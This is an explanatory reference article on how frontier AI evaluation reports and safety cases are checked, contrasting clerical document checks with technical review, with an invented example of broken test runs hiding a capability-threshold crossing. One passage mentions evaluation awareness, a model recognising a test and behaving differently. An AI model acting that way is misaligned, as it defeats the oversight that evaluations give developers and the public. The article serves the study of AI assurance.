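# Technical review or clerical checking of AI evaluations and safety cases

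## What is checked, and the two ways of checking it

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, test those systems for dangerous abilities before training them further, using them in-house or releasing them. They write up the tests and, increasingly, a safety case, which argues that the system is safe enough for the next step. Someone else may then check these documents. The checker may confirm only that the required documents exist and agree with one another, or may examine the tests, data and reasoning. Both are called "review", so a sentence such as "an independent party reviewed the safety case" could describe either.

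### The documents and what hangs on them

An evaluation report is a developer's or tester's account of tests run on an AI system, with methods, results and conclusions. Many of these tests check whether the system has reached a capability threshold. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, describes the usual process in its technical report *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). Developers specify in advance the capabilities that would pose an intolerable risk without safeguards, such as the ability to help people with basic technical training make and use biological or chemical weapons. The assessment tests whether a model has any of these capabilities, and the result informs the next decision about development or release.

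A safety case is a wider document that gives a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) adds the word "defensible", which implies that someone will challenge the argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides the document into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, and gives examples of each. The sample objective is to keep the chance that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. The scope is a model that anyone with a free online account can use, with an AI monitor that flags suspected misuse to staff. The argument is that the model cannot do serious harm even if it tries, because its capabilities stay below a list of red lines. The evidence includes a record of how experts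 chose the red lines, a report from outside testers who attacked the system, and an evaluation report with its methodology, results and test script.

The evaluation report is usually one piece of evidence in a larger argument, which can fail even when the report is right. For example, a model may fall below every red line while the red lines are set in the wrong place. For this reason, Buhl and colleagues insist that the developer must show that the risk is acceptable, not just complete a checklist of good practices. The system is assumed to be unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise. The developer must therefore show not only that it followed its safety framework, its standing policy for managing such risks, but also why following the framework makes the system safe. Some developers instead publish a risk report, which assesses the risk their models pose and serves much the same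 purpose with less formal structure.

The developer writes the safety case, an internal or external reviewer checks it, and a decision-maker such as a board or a regulator decides whether to build, deploy, buy or license the system. Sometimes the regulator both reviews the case and makes the decision. Buhl and colleagues report that the main criticism of safety cases is that they can give a false sense of assurance, because an adequate one is hard to write and hard to review. If the critics are right, it matters a great deal how the reviewer checks the case.

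Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a policy on severe risks, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until safeguards sufficiently reduce the associated risks. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs such safeguards during development. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards, the top leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". The guidelines cover only this kind of training, not deployment, as The Indian Express noted in *How OpenAI plans to make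 training AI models safer*. By November the company listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced, and in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) it required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release.

### Clerical checking, technical review and five depths

Clerical checking means confirming that required documents, sections, signatures and figures are present and consistent, without judging whether the work behind them is sound. In technical review, experts judge whether the methods, data and reasoning support the conclusion.

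According to *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a commentary by Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) on OpenAI's training guidelines, the guidelines provide for written dissents and for approval by the research lead, the Head of Safety and the Chief Scientist. A clerical checker can confirm that the three signatures are on file and that the form has a place for dissents, but only a technical reviewer can judge whether the signatories had good reason to sign.

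*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) includes a mock scoring sheet for the objective that a safety case should remain accurate after deployment. The sheet has five yes-or-no items: two named staff who monitor the case, an escalation protocol for incidents, a system for sorting user feedback, a quarterly review of threats, and a meeting after each release. A company could truthfully get a yes on all five items while its safety case was badly out of date, because no item requires the reviewer to compare the case with the model. The paper offers the sheet only as an illustration, and it warns that reviews of vague commitments may turn into box-ticking. It also lists sources that would allow a much deeper review, including system logs and the reviewer's own tests. The term "compliance review" can therefore refer to either a clerical or a technical check.

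The ladder below orders checks by depth of review, meaning how far each check goes from the finished document towards the system. The ordering is this reference's own and does not come from any standard or regulator.

| Depth | What the reviewer does | What the reviewer needs | Kind of check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Presence | Confirms that required documents, sections and signatures exist | The documents and a list of requirements | Clerical |
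| 2. Consistency | Compares figures, dates, model versions and statements across the documents | The documents | Clerical |
| 3. Argument | Judges whether the methods and results, as reported, support the conclusion | The documents, plus expertise in testing and in the risk | Technical |
| 4. Underlying record | Compares the report with the raw results, transcripts, code and test settings behind it | The developer's files | Technical |
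| 5. Repeated or new tests | Runs the developer's tests again, or runs different ones | The model, tools and computing power | Technical |

An expert who reads only the document can't get past depth 3. A more skilled expert can ask better questions about the argument but still can't see what happened during the tests. The reviewer needs the underlying record for that, especially the transcripts, which are the full logs of what the AI system wrote and did in each test run. The record also has to be trustworthy. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's September guidelines recommend that developers keep agents' transcripts in tamper-proof form, for example in storage that doesn't allow edits after writing.

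A deeper check does not always include the shallower ones. An outside team can attack a model with its own methods (depth 5) without opening the developer's logs (depth 4). Access to material also does not determine how deeply a reviewer checks it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* sorts a reviewer's possible sources into four tiers (structural, procedural, operational and technical), and puts evaluation results, logs and the reviewer's own testing in the technical tier. But a reviewer with permission to read the logs may only note that a folder of logs exists, which is a presence check on technical material.

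### One report at five depths

An invented example shows what each depth of checking can reveal. A developer has decided that a model needs extra safeguards before release if it solves at least 20% of a set of 100 dangerous-capability tasks. According to the evaluation report, the model attempted each task once and solved 12, so it is below the threshold. The logs show that a tool the model needed, such as the command line, stopped working in 45 of the 100 runs, and the scoring script counted each of those runs as an unsolved task. All 12 successes came from the 55 runs in which the tool worked, a rate of 21.8%.

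At the depth of presence, the report passes. It has a methods section, a results table, a conclusion and the right signatures.

It also passes a consistency check, since the summary and the table both give 12, and 12 out of 100 is 12%. A clerical checker could catch the problem only if an appendix happened to mention 55 completed runs. The checker could then notice the conflict with the 100 given elsewhere and raise it without knowing which number mattered.

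An expert checking at the depth of argument can do more, though here some of the expertise makes the report look better. With only 100 tasks, chance alone could move the score, so the expert might compute a margin of error. The 95% confidence interval around 12 out of 100 (by the Wilson method, a standard formula for proportions) runs from about 7.0% to 19.8%, all of it under the threshold. The expert can still notice that the report omits how many runs broke and how the script scored them, and ask. In Assurance 2.0, a method for building and challenging safety cases, that doubt would count as a possible defeater, a specific doubt which, if true, breaks a step of the argument. The expert cannot settle it from the document alone.

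A reviewer who checks the underlying record opens the logs and finds the 45 tool failures. This is the first depth at which the error is reliably visible, and reaching it doesn't require running the model, but the reviewer must then judge what to do next. The 21.8% figure is a fair estimate only if the tool failures were unrelated to whether the model would have solved the task, so that the 55 working runs fairly represent all 100. If the tool tended to break during long runs, the lost tasks were probably harder and 21.8% is too high. If the model crashed the tool by issuing malformed commands, a reviewer could reasonably count those runs as real failures and leave the score at 12%.

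Without the assumption, the reviewer can infer from the logs only that the model would have solved between 12 of the 100 tasks (none of the lost 45) and 57 (all of them). It would have reached the threshold by solving at least 8 of the lost 45, or 17.8%, which is a lower rate than it achieved on the tasks where the tool worked. The smaller sample also widens the margin of error, and the interval around 12 out of 55 runs from about 13% to 34%. The reviewer cannot conclude from this that the model is over the threshold, but the report gives no good reason to say it is under. The decision to release without extra safeguards depended on the model being under the threshold.

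A reviewer who repeats the tests can replace the assumption with an observation by repairing the tool, running the 45 tasks again and scoring the results. New tests can also improve the elicitation, which is the effort to bring out a model's full abilities through prompts, tools or further training. However, a reviewer who reruns the developer's setup without repairing the tool may well get a score near 12 again and report that the result replicates. Reading the logs protects against this mistake.

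### The Frontier Model Forum's categories

Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the best-developed industry classification of outside checks, divides them differently, into three functions: confirmation, robustness and supplementation. In a confirmatory assessment, the outsider examines the developer's own evaluation. In a robustness assessment, the outsider uses its own methods, either open-ended testing or adversarial testing, which means trying to break the safeguards as an attacker would. Supplementation means lending the developer expertise or staff, and is not mainly a check on anyone's claims.

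Confirmation and robustness assessments differ in whose method the assessor uses, which is separate from how deep the assessment goes. The Forum divides confirmation into replication testing, methodology review and holistic review, which span several depths. In replication testing, the assessor reruns the developer's tests, which places it at depth 5. Robustness assessments are also at depth 5, because the assessor runs tests there too. In a methodology review, experts ask whether a test measures what it is meant to measure, for example whether a hacking exercise tests real offensive skill or only puzzle-solving. In a holistic review, they trace the reasoning from the test results to the safety conclusion and look for unstated assumptions or selective use of data. Both kinds of review mostly stop at depth 3.

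The Forum acknowledges that methodology review cannot catch implementation errors or runtime problems that emerge only in actual testing, which would include the 45 broken runs. It also says that the documents used in holistic review represent the intended design rather than the system in operation. The developer in the invented example could therefore commission two of the three kinds of confirmation, receive competent work from both teams, and still not learn that the tool had failed. The Forum has no separate category for reading the developer's raw results and transcripts without rerunning anything, although that is the easiest way to find the error.

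The Frontier Model Forum's advice on when to check more closely also deserves some caution. It suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for models far from a critical threshold. Full replication is expensive, so assessors usually concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. This is a sensible way to spend a limited budget, but it uses the reported score to decide whether that score needs checking. In the invented report, the score of 12% looks comfortably below the 20% limit because of the mistake.

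The categories also do not yet match the terms other industries use. The Frontier Model Forum planned a further publication mapping its three functions to established terms such as verification and validation, but its *Publications* page did not list one as of September 2026.

### Independence is a separate question

A reviewer is independent to the extent that they don't rely on the developer for money, answer to its managers, or need its approval to choose the scope of the review or publish the findings. Independence is separate from depth, which concerns what the reviewer does, so a review can have much of one and little of the other.

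An outside reviewer's work can be purely clerical. A large accounting firm that marks the five-item sheet described earlier is outside the developer's management and may have a reputation to protect, but it examines no tests. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* rates the big accounting firms high on experience of compliance reviews and low on AI expertise. It gives AI evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research the opposite ratings, and suggests that the two kinds could work together. Being an outsider also doesn't guarantee much independence. The same paper points out that auditors want to keep large clients, and that small auditors may feel this pressure more because one client can supply much of their income. It adds that a reviewer who also sells the company consulting or model evaluations has a conflict of interest.

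An insider can do a thorough technical review. An engineer at the developer who opens the logs and finds the 45 broken runs has reviewed the evaluation at depth 4, and may be better placed to do so than anyone outside. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that internal staff can carry out open-ended assessments if they are sufficiently independent of the teams that ran the original tests. But the engineer may lack the power to make the developer act on the finding. A manager can overrule it, and the public may never hear of it.

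Outside assessors can have deep access but only partial independence. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose work is meant to complement the company's safety cases. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the company as saying that the assessors receive model checkpoints (saved versions of a model from different points in training), source code, and training and evaluation data, depending on what an evaluation needs. This access is enough for work at depths 4 and 5. The terms on publication are more restrictive. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but cannot do so merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removal affects what readers can judge. Apollo may not publish what it learned in conversation with employees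 unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Some writers define auditing to require both properties. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous verification of developers' claims by third parties with deep, secure access to non-public information. It grades audits by assurance levels, which indicate how much confidence a review can give. By this definition, neither the accounting firm with its sheet nor the engineer with the logs has carried out an audit, because the firm lacks the access and the engineer is not a third party.

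## What each kind of check can detect in principle

### Validity, soundness and consistency

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. In the invented example, the developer argues that a model below the threshold needs no extra safeguards, that this model is below it, and that this model therefore needs none. The argument is valid, but because of the 45 broken runs, nobody has shown that it is sound.

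A consistent argument is not necessarily valid. Statements are consistent if they could all be true at once. Suppose a safety case reports that a model refused all 200 harmful requests tested in English, and concludes that nobody can misuse it in any language. Both statements could be true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from the test result. A clerical checker who confirms that a document is complete and consistent has not tested whether its argument is valid, and cannot test its premises. An expert reader can test validity, but can usually judge only whether the premises are plausible, not whether they are true.

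Aircraft certification has a similar distinction. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, calls software correct if it meets its written requirements, and perfect if it would never cause a safety failure however long it ran. For example, a fuel system could move fuel between tanks exactly as its requirements specify and still unbalance the aircraft because the requirements are wrong. Rushby adds that most software errors come from incorrect requirements, so someone who only compares the product with its requirements will miss most errors.

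A reviewer who finds a hole in the argument has shown that the developer lacks a good reason for its claim, not that the system is dangerous. A contributor to *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), a discussion on the System Safety Mailing List, pointed out that systems with very poor safety arguments often turn out to be acceptably safe in operation.

### How much a pass should change belief

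Bayes' rule gives the amount by which the result of a check should change someone's belief that a case is sound. In its odds form, the rule is:

odds after the check = odds before the check × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio for a result, pass or fail, is the share of sound cases that get that result divided by the share of flawed cases that get it. The figures below are illustrative.

Suppose that 80% of safety cases are sound, which is odds of 4 to 1, and that a clerical check passes 98% of the sound cases and 90% of the flawed ones, since most flaws don't show up in the paperwork. A pass multiplies the odds that a case is sound by 0.98 / 0.90, or about 1.09. This raises them to 4.36 to 1, a probability of about 81%. A fail multiplies the odds by 0.02 / 0.10, or 0.2, which lowers them to 0.8 to 1, a probability of about 44%.

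A technical review is stricter with both sound and flawed cases. It passes 90% of sound cases and 30% of flawed ones, so a pass triples the odds that a case is sound to 12 to 1, or a probability of about 92%. A fail lowers that probability to about 36%.

On these figures, a clerical fail is strong evidence that a case is flawed, but a clerical pass is only weak evidence that it is sound. Out of 1,000 cases, 200 of them flawed, the clerical checker fails only 36, of which 20 are flawed, and passes the other 180 flawed cases. The technical reviewer catches 140 of the flawed cases but also wrongly fails 80 sound ones.

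The lesson depends on the pass rates, and some plausible changes overturn it.

| Check (prior 80%, all figures illustrative) | Sound cases that pass | Flawed cases that pass | Probability sound after a pass | Probability sound after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerical, as above | 98% | 90% | 81% | 44% |
| Clerical, where good teams also make many slips in paperwork | 91% | 90% | 80% | 78% |
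| Clerical, where developers have learned to fill in the form | 98% | 98% | 80% | 80% |
| Clerical, where most flaws show up in the documents | 98% | 35% | 92% | 11% |
| Technical, as above | 90% | 30% | 92% | 36% |
| Technical, by a reviewer inclined to agree | 95% | 85% | 82% | 57% |

Failing a clerical check is weak evidence of a flaw when sound cases also have messy paperwork, or when every developer has learned to produce tidy documents. If flaws reliably show up in the documents, passing a clerical check is as valuable as passing a technical review. An expert who tends to agree with the developer adds little more than a clerk does and costs much more.

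The starting belief also matters. If only half of all cases are sound, a clerical pass raises the probability that a case is sound from 50% to 52%, and a technical pass raises it to 75%. Raising confidence from 80% to 99% takes a likelihood ratio of about 25. To reach that ratio, a reviewer who passes 90% of sound cases would have to pass fewer than 4% of flawed ones.

### How Assurance 2.0 tests a safety case

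A reviewer who is inclined to agree may have the same qualifications as one who catches 70% of flaws, so what matters is what they do with the document. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) lists four things for the reviewer to test: the logic, the theories, the evidence and the handling of defeaters. Its method arranges a case as a tree, with the main claim at the top, smaller claims below it, and evidence at the bottom.

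The reviewer tests the logic by asking at each branch whether the smaller claims guarantee the larger one. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a claim that a test process is sound. Three smaller claims support it: the "oracle" that decides whether each test result is correct is sound, the test procedure is sound, and the software tested is the software in use. Even if all three are true, the larger claim doesn't follow unless nothing else could make the process unsound. They therefore add a side claim that nothing else could, which needs its own evidence. An AI safety case that lists five dangerous abilities and shows that a model lacks them all needs the same kind of side claim, that no other ability matters.

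A published template for cyber misuse shows the sort of fault this test is meant to find. It divides the claim that a system poses no unacceptable cyber risk into two, one about conventional attacks and one about novel attacks. Feakins and colleagues object that the second claim rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why the evidence supports it. A clerical checker would pass the claim because it has evidence attached.

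In this method, a theory is a general account of why some kind of evidence supports some kind of claim, such as an account of what makes testing sound. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that developers write theories separately from any one safety case, so that experts can review them once and other developers can reuse them. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) defines them as reusable templates. The reviewer of a particular case then asks whether the theory fits that system.

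Evidence has to do more than agree with the claim. It also has to be less likely if the claim is false. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, a developer supports its oracle with evidence that the oracle worked well on the previous version of the software. That sounds reassuring until the reviewer asks whether the requirements have changed since then. If they have, the old results would look the same whether or not the oracle judges the new requirements correctly. One formula the authors cite for the weight of evidence, by Kemeny and Oppenheim, is:

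(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

Here P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(e | not c) is the probability if the claim is false. The old oracle results score zero. With the illustrative figures above, the formula gives a clerical pass a weight of 0.04 and a technical pass 0.5. The scoring script in the invented example is also an oracle, so there must also be evidence that it is sound.

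An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the evidence doesn't support the claim, such as the 45 broken runs. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a demonstration that the model can do what the developer says it can't. Bloomfield and Rushby want the developer to search for both kinds and record how it dealt with each. Some doubts will remain, and the developer must examine them and openly decide to accept them. They also suggest that a separate team write a countercase, an argument that the system is unsafe, which is easier than arguing that it is safe because one strong defeater is enough to make the case.

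Even reviewing defeaters, the possible objections to a safety case, can become clerical. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a proposal to express confidence as the number of defeaters resolved out of the total identified. A clerk could confirm that a developer had resolved 12 out of 12, but not whether those 12 were the serious ones or whether the answers were any good. A team that searched less thoroughly would also have had fewer to resolve.

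*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) tries the method on a seven-part fragment of the cyber misuse case. To be 95% confident in the fragment's main claim, a reviewer would need to be 99.3% confident in each part. With 95% confidence in each part, confidence in the main claim falls to about 70%. The calculation assumes that the parts are independent and that all must hold, so a case with separate lines of support for the same claim could do better. The result still suggests that a reviewer can find every part of a long argument convincing and have good reason to doubt the whole.

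### Leveson's objection about confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, doubts that reviewers can do this work reliably. She made the argument in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) and summarised it in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a thread on the System Safety Mailing List. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is, because of confirmation bias, and Leveson thinks reviewers are as prone to this as authors. She prefers prescriptive regulation, which requires developers to follow specific procedures drawn from past experience. She argues that a developer who has to follow a fixed process can't choose which information the regulator sees.

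Leveson's other objections concern the regulator. She argues that no regulator can be an expert in every kind of argument a developer might make, and she includes herself among those who couldn't do the job well. She describes a European regulator who accepted risk calculations because his industry's systems had become too complex for his staff to understand. When she asked how they could know whether the calculations were reasonable, he had no answer. Staffing is also a problem. By her figures, Norway had about 100 staff overseeing 105 offshore oil installations, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500.

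Peter Wilkinson, who helped regulate North Sea oil for the British government in the 1990s, answered Leveson's paper in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He argues that prescriptive rules also rest on a claim that needs evidence, namely that anyone who follows them will be safe. He accepts that confirmation bias is a danger and says this is why British and Australian regulators put so much weight on rigorous challenge. He also finds no support for Leveson's claim that offshore oil had much higher accident rates under safety cases.

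In the mailing-list thread, Les Chambers, who had written a safety case for a railway, argued that developers select their facts under any kind of regulation. He added that even a beautiful record of a review often has no bearing on whether the review was any good. Peter Ladkin asked why, if the bias is so strong, the company engineers who certify civil aircraft don't show it. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, another participant said they had seen companies submit the same case for the same equipment under both systems and had noticed no systematic bias in the assessors.

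These replies show that prescriptive regulation isn't immune to bias, but they don't show that reviewers of safety cases resist it. Seeing no bias is weak evidence when nobody has checked whether the reviewers' decisions were correct. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, reject some common criticisms of safety cases but treat confirmation bias as a credible one, and they call the evidence for the value of safety cases poor. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports that it may be impossible to produce a safety case without the bias. Accident statistics can't settle the dispute either. Leveson warned against linking countries' accident rates to their style of regulation, and her own appeal to civil aviation's good record is open to the same objection.

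### Power's objection to audits of control systems

Leveson objects mainly to technical review. An argument by Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, applies more to clerical checks. In *The Audit Society* (1999), he argues that auditors increasingly check an organisation's internal systems of control rather than the activity those systems control. The AI equivalent is an auditor who confirms that a developer has a procedure for approving evaluations but never looks at an evaluation. Power also thinks that people expect more from such audits than auditors can deliver, and that audits change organisations, often for the worse, as staff make their work easier to audit. The MIT Energy Initiative's *risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a similar "paperwork culture", in which employees spend their time arguing that a system is safe and little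 time making it safe.

Other accounting scholars have challenged Power's account. Humphrey and Owen (2000) reviewed it critically but constructively in *Debating the 'Power' of Audit*, and Maltby (2007) titled her reply *There is no such thing as audit society*. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024), Power addresses criticisms of his thesis, including the question of how the effects he described persist and change. He answers with a model of how the audit trail itself shapes an organisation.

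There is also a practical reason to check controls, since nobody can inspect every decision in a large company, and good controls make it more likely that the decisions an auditor didn't see were sound. But unless someone has shown that the controls work, an auditor who confirms that they exist learns little about the activity they govern.

### When checking documents is enough

Clerical checking has several advantages over expert review. It is cheap enough for a regulator to apply to every developer and every release. It is repeatable, because two people with the same list and documents should get the same result. It also leaves little room for discretion. A developer can charm or wear down an expert who is judging whether an argument is convincing, but will find it harder to dispute that a required section is missing. In the illustrative figures, the few cases that fail are also worth an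 expert's time.

A clerical check can be sufficient when it relies on technical work that experts have already done. Suppose engineers have shown that helmets that pass a certain impact test protect people's heads in real crashes. An inspector at the port then only needs to confirm that each model has a genuine certificate from that test.

Rushby describes standards in much the same way. The people who write a standard in effect build a generic safety case for a class of systems and use it to decide what evidence to require, but they rarely write the argument down. Later checkers can confirm that the evidence exists without rebuilding the argument, which saves a great deal of effort. But if the standard doesn't suit a particular system, the gap may go unnoticed, because the evidence only has to satisfy the standard.

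Rushby's main example is DO-178B, a set of guidelines for aircraft software. It lists 66 objectives, such as particular reviews and tests. All 66 apply to software whose failure could be catastrophic, and 28 apply to the least critical software that has any objectives. When Rushby wrote, no crash in passenger service had been blamed on software error. Flight-control software later played a part in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. Rushby attributes the earlier record partly to the guidelines and partly to how the industry works. Investigators study every accident, and their lessons go into later standards. New generations of aircraft arrive 10 or 20 years apart and resemble the old ones, and a small number of experienced companies build them.

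DO-178B also relies on more than clerical checking. Engineers approved by the US aviation regulator but employed by the manufacturers follow each project and review it at set stages, and they need to understand why the objectives are there. One objective requires demanding tests of the code's branches, written from the requirements. Its obvious purpose is thorough testing, but Rushby points out that it also forces engineers to write detailed requirements and exposes code that should never run. A manufacturer that substituted another thorough test could lose the other two benefits, and a checker who knew only the wording of the rule wouldn't notice.

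Document checks are therefore enough when four conditions hold. First, someone has validated the link between the required evidence and the safety claim. Second, the system belongs to the class for which they validated it. Third, the documents accurately describe tests that took place. Fourth, a developer can't easily produce the right documents without doing the work behind them.

### Whether AI evaluations meet these conditions

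Frontier AI evaluations mostly lack validated standards at present. Barrett and colleagues point out that car electronics have ISO 26262 and aircraft software has DO-178C, the successor to DO-178B, but frontier AI has no equivalent, so developers have to decide for themselves how much assurance is enough. A model's score on a set of hacking tasks may be a good guide to the harm it could help someone do, but a checker has no validated standard for converting that score into an estimate of harm.

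The second condition is hard to meet because the systems change quickly. Wilkinson argues that the US Navy can use prescriptive rules for its nuclear submarines because it operates only a few similar classes of them, whereas offshore oil installations vary too much. Frontier models resemble the oil installations in this respect. A new model may use tools that the old test didn't allow for. It may also show evaluation awareness, recognising the test and behaving differently than it would in use. The same score on the same test can then mean different things for different models. A low score may also result from poor elicitation, such as weak prompts, rather than a weak model.

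Some researchers have proposed turning safety case arguments into hard standards, which would make clerical checks more useful. Feakins and colleagues object that a safety case should stay flexible and specific to its context, and they warn of "paper safety", in which a case becomes a rubber stamp. Their objection is stronger for arguments about a whole system than for narrow questions with settled answers. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example of a test process, a clerk can check that the tested software is the software in use by comparing version identifiers, if the identifiers are reliable. The example's claims about the oracle and the procedure still need an expert. A clerk can similarly check whether a developer tested the model it released and whether it ran every test it promised to run.

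### Where expert judgement is weak

Experts may still get those harder questions wrong. Their judgements are difficult to reproduce, and Barrett and colleagues note that outsiders have little reason to trust a probability if they can't see the reasoning behind it. To address this, they try a version of the Delphi method, a structured way of combining expert estimates, with language models in place of the experts. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but they can still be consistently wrong, and models with similar training may miss the same problems.

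Putting numbers on expert confidence can also make it look more reliable than it is. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study in which Graydon and Holloway examined 12 methods for calculating confidence in a safety argument and got implausible results from all 12 by altering the inventors' own examples. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* observes that proponents usually offer a worked example with a plausible answer instead of a controlled experiment. The same caution applies to the Bayesian example above, whose conclusion depends on the assumption that technical reviewers pass only 30% of flawed cases.

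Theory can't supply that percentage, but Andrew Rae, a safety researcher then at the University of York, suggested in the 2014 thread that experiments could. He wanted to know which errors reviewers are good and bad at finding, whether an explicit safety argument helps or hinders them, and how much worse they do if they have been led to expect that the system is safe.

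## Experiments on checklists and expert reviewers

Researchers have run experiments similar to Rae's, using scientific papers instead of safety cases. A journal sends a manuscript to outside experts, who advise the editor on whether to publish it and tell the authors what to fix. Like an evaluation report, the manuscript describes tests, results and conclusions to readers who did not see the work. Medical journals' counterpart to the clerical checker's list is the reporting guideline, which sets out what an article must tell its readers. CONSORT covers randomised trials, STROBE covers observational studies and ARRIVE covers experiments on animals. One ARRIVE item requires authors to explain how they decided on the number of animals, and a clear explanation meets it even if the choice was bad.

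### A statistician or a checklist

The most direct comparison comes from *Medicina Clínica*, a Spanish medical weekly. Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues (2007), in *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles*, randomly assigned its papers to four groups. Two clinical reviewers read every paper, as usual. The first group had only this review, the second also had a statistical reviewer, the third had clinical reviewers who received a letter suggesting checklists such as CONSORT, and the fourth had both the statistician and the letter. Two evaluators who did not know which group each paper was in then scored the first and final versions of 115 papers. They rated 36 aspects of each version from 1 to 5, for a total between 36 and 180.

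Papers started at an average of 84.5 points. Between the first version and the last, they gained 4.5 and 4.7 points in the two groups without a statistician, and 9.1 and 11.3 points in the two groups with one. Cobo and colleagues estimated that the statistician added 5.5 points (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 6.7) and the checklist added 0.9 points (−0.3 to 2.1). The statistician helped most with the description of quantitative methods and the clarity of the results. The checklist significantly improved two of the 36 items and significantly worsened two others.

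Those intervals look too narrow. The paper gives a standard deviation of 6.4 points for the change in score. With 55 papers in the statistician groups and 60 in the others, that implies an interval of roughly 3.2 to 7.8 for the statistician, and a similar calculation gives −1.4 to 3.2 for the checklist. A second analysis in the paper, which allows for the evaluators' guesses about who had reviewed what, gives 3.4 to 8.5 for the statistician. So the trial still supports an effect from the statistician, but a checklist effect of two or three points remains possible.

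Papers in the statistician groups had three reviewers instead of two, and Cobo and colleagues accept that the gain may come from the extra reviewer rather than from statistical expertise. The experiment was also a weak test of the checklist, because the journal only suggested it in a letter and nobody recorded whether the reviewers used it. The experiment therefore compared adding an expert with suggesting a checklist, which is quite different from comparing an expert with a diligent clerk.

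*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (2016), a meta-analysis, pools the trial with a smaller one and estimates the benefit of a statistician at 0.58 standard deviations (0.19 to 0.98) and that of a checklist at 0.19 (−0.22 to 0.61). The pooled result for statisticians rests on 105 manuscripts, and the same research group ran both trials at the same journal, so it provides little independent confirmation.

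### A statistician with a checklist

The group's next trial combined a checklist with an expert reviewer. In *Effect of using reporting guidelines during peer review*, Cobo, Cortés and colleagues (2011) took 92 papers that had already passed conventional review at *Medicina Clínica* and allocated 51 to an additional review. Erik Cobo, a senior statistician, wrote all the additional reviews. He went through the relevant guideline, usually STROBE, and asked the authors for whatever was missing. On average, he spent 28 minutes reading each paper and 41 minutes writing the review.

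The additional review raised overall quality by an estimated 0.25 points on a five-point scale (−0.05 to 0.54). Four papers in the comparison group received the extra review by mistake, and when the researchers grouped papers by the reviews they actually received, the effect was 0.33 (0.03 to 0.63). Quality rose in 43% of the papers with an additional review and 20% of the others. This suggests that an expert who works through a checklist and sends authors specific requests improves papers somewhat, though less than the researchers had hoped. It doesn't separate the expert's contribution from the checklist's. Most of Cobo's requests followed the guideline's wording closely, but some went well beyond it, such as asking authors whether their results would hold with a different cut-off point.

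Both trials used versions of the same scoring instrument, which limits what they can establish. Cobo and colleagues point out that it rates the report, "not the quality of the research itself". A paper could score higher because its authors had admitted a weakness more openly, which is useful to readers but doesn't make the research sounder. In the 2011 trial, the instrument also overlapped with the extra reviewer's requests, because the reviewer asked for key items in the reporting guidelines and 28 of the instrument's 36 specific items corresponded to them.

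The authors also acted less fully on his requests than on those of the conventional reviewers. Their compliance scored 2.70 out of 5 for his requests and 3.08 for the others. The researchers suggest that one reason is that authors who did not have the guidelines in mind during the study struggle to satisfy them afterwards. An AI developer could have the same problem if it never recorded which test runs broke, because it couldn't add the number when a reviewer asked for it.

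### When authors fill in the form

A journal might expect a better result if it asked the authors themselves to complete the checklist and held up their papers until they did. Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019), in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, tested this at *PLOS ONE*, in a trial known as IICARus. They randomised 1,689 manuscripts on animal research. For half of them, the journal told the authors to complete an ARRIVE checklist and give the page on which the manuscript dealt with each item. Trained assessors then compared the 672 manuscripts that the journal accepted with the guidelines. (The abstract gives 762, but the two groups it lists add up to 672, which is the kind of slip that a consistency check catches.)

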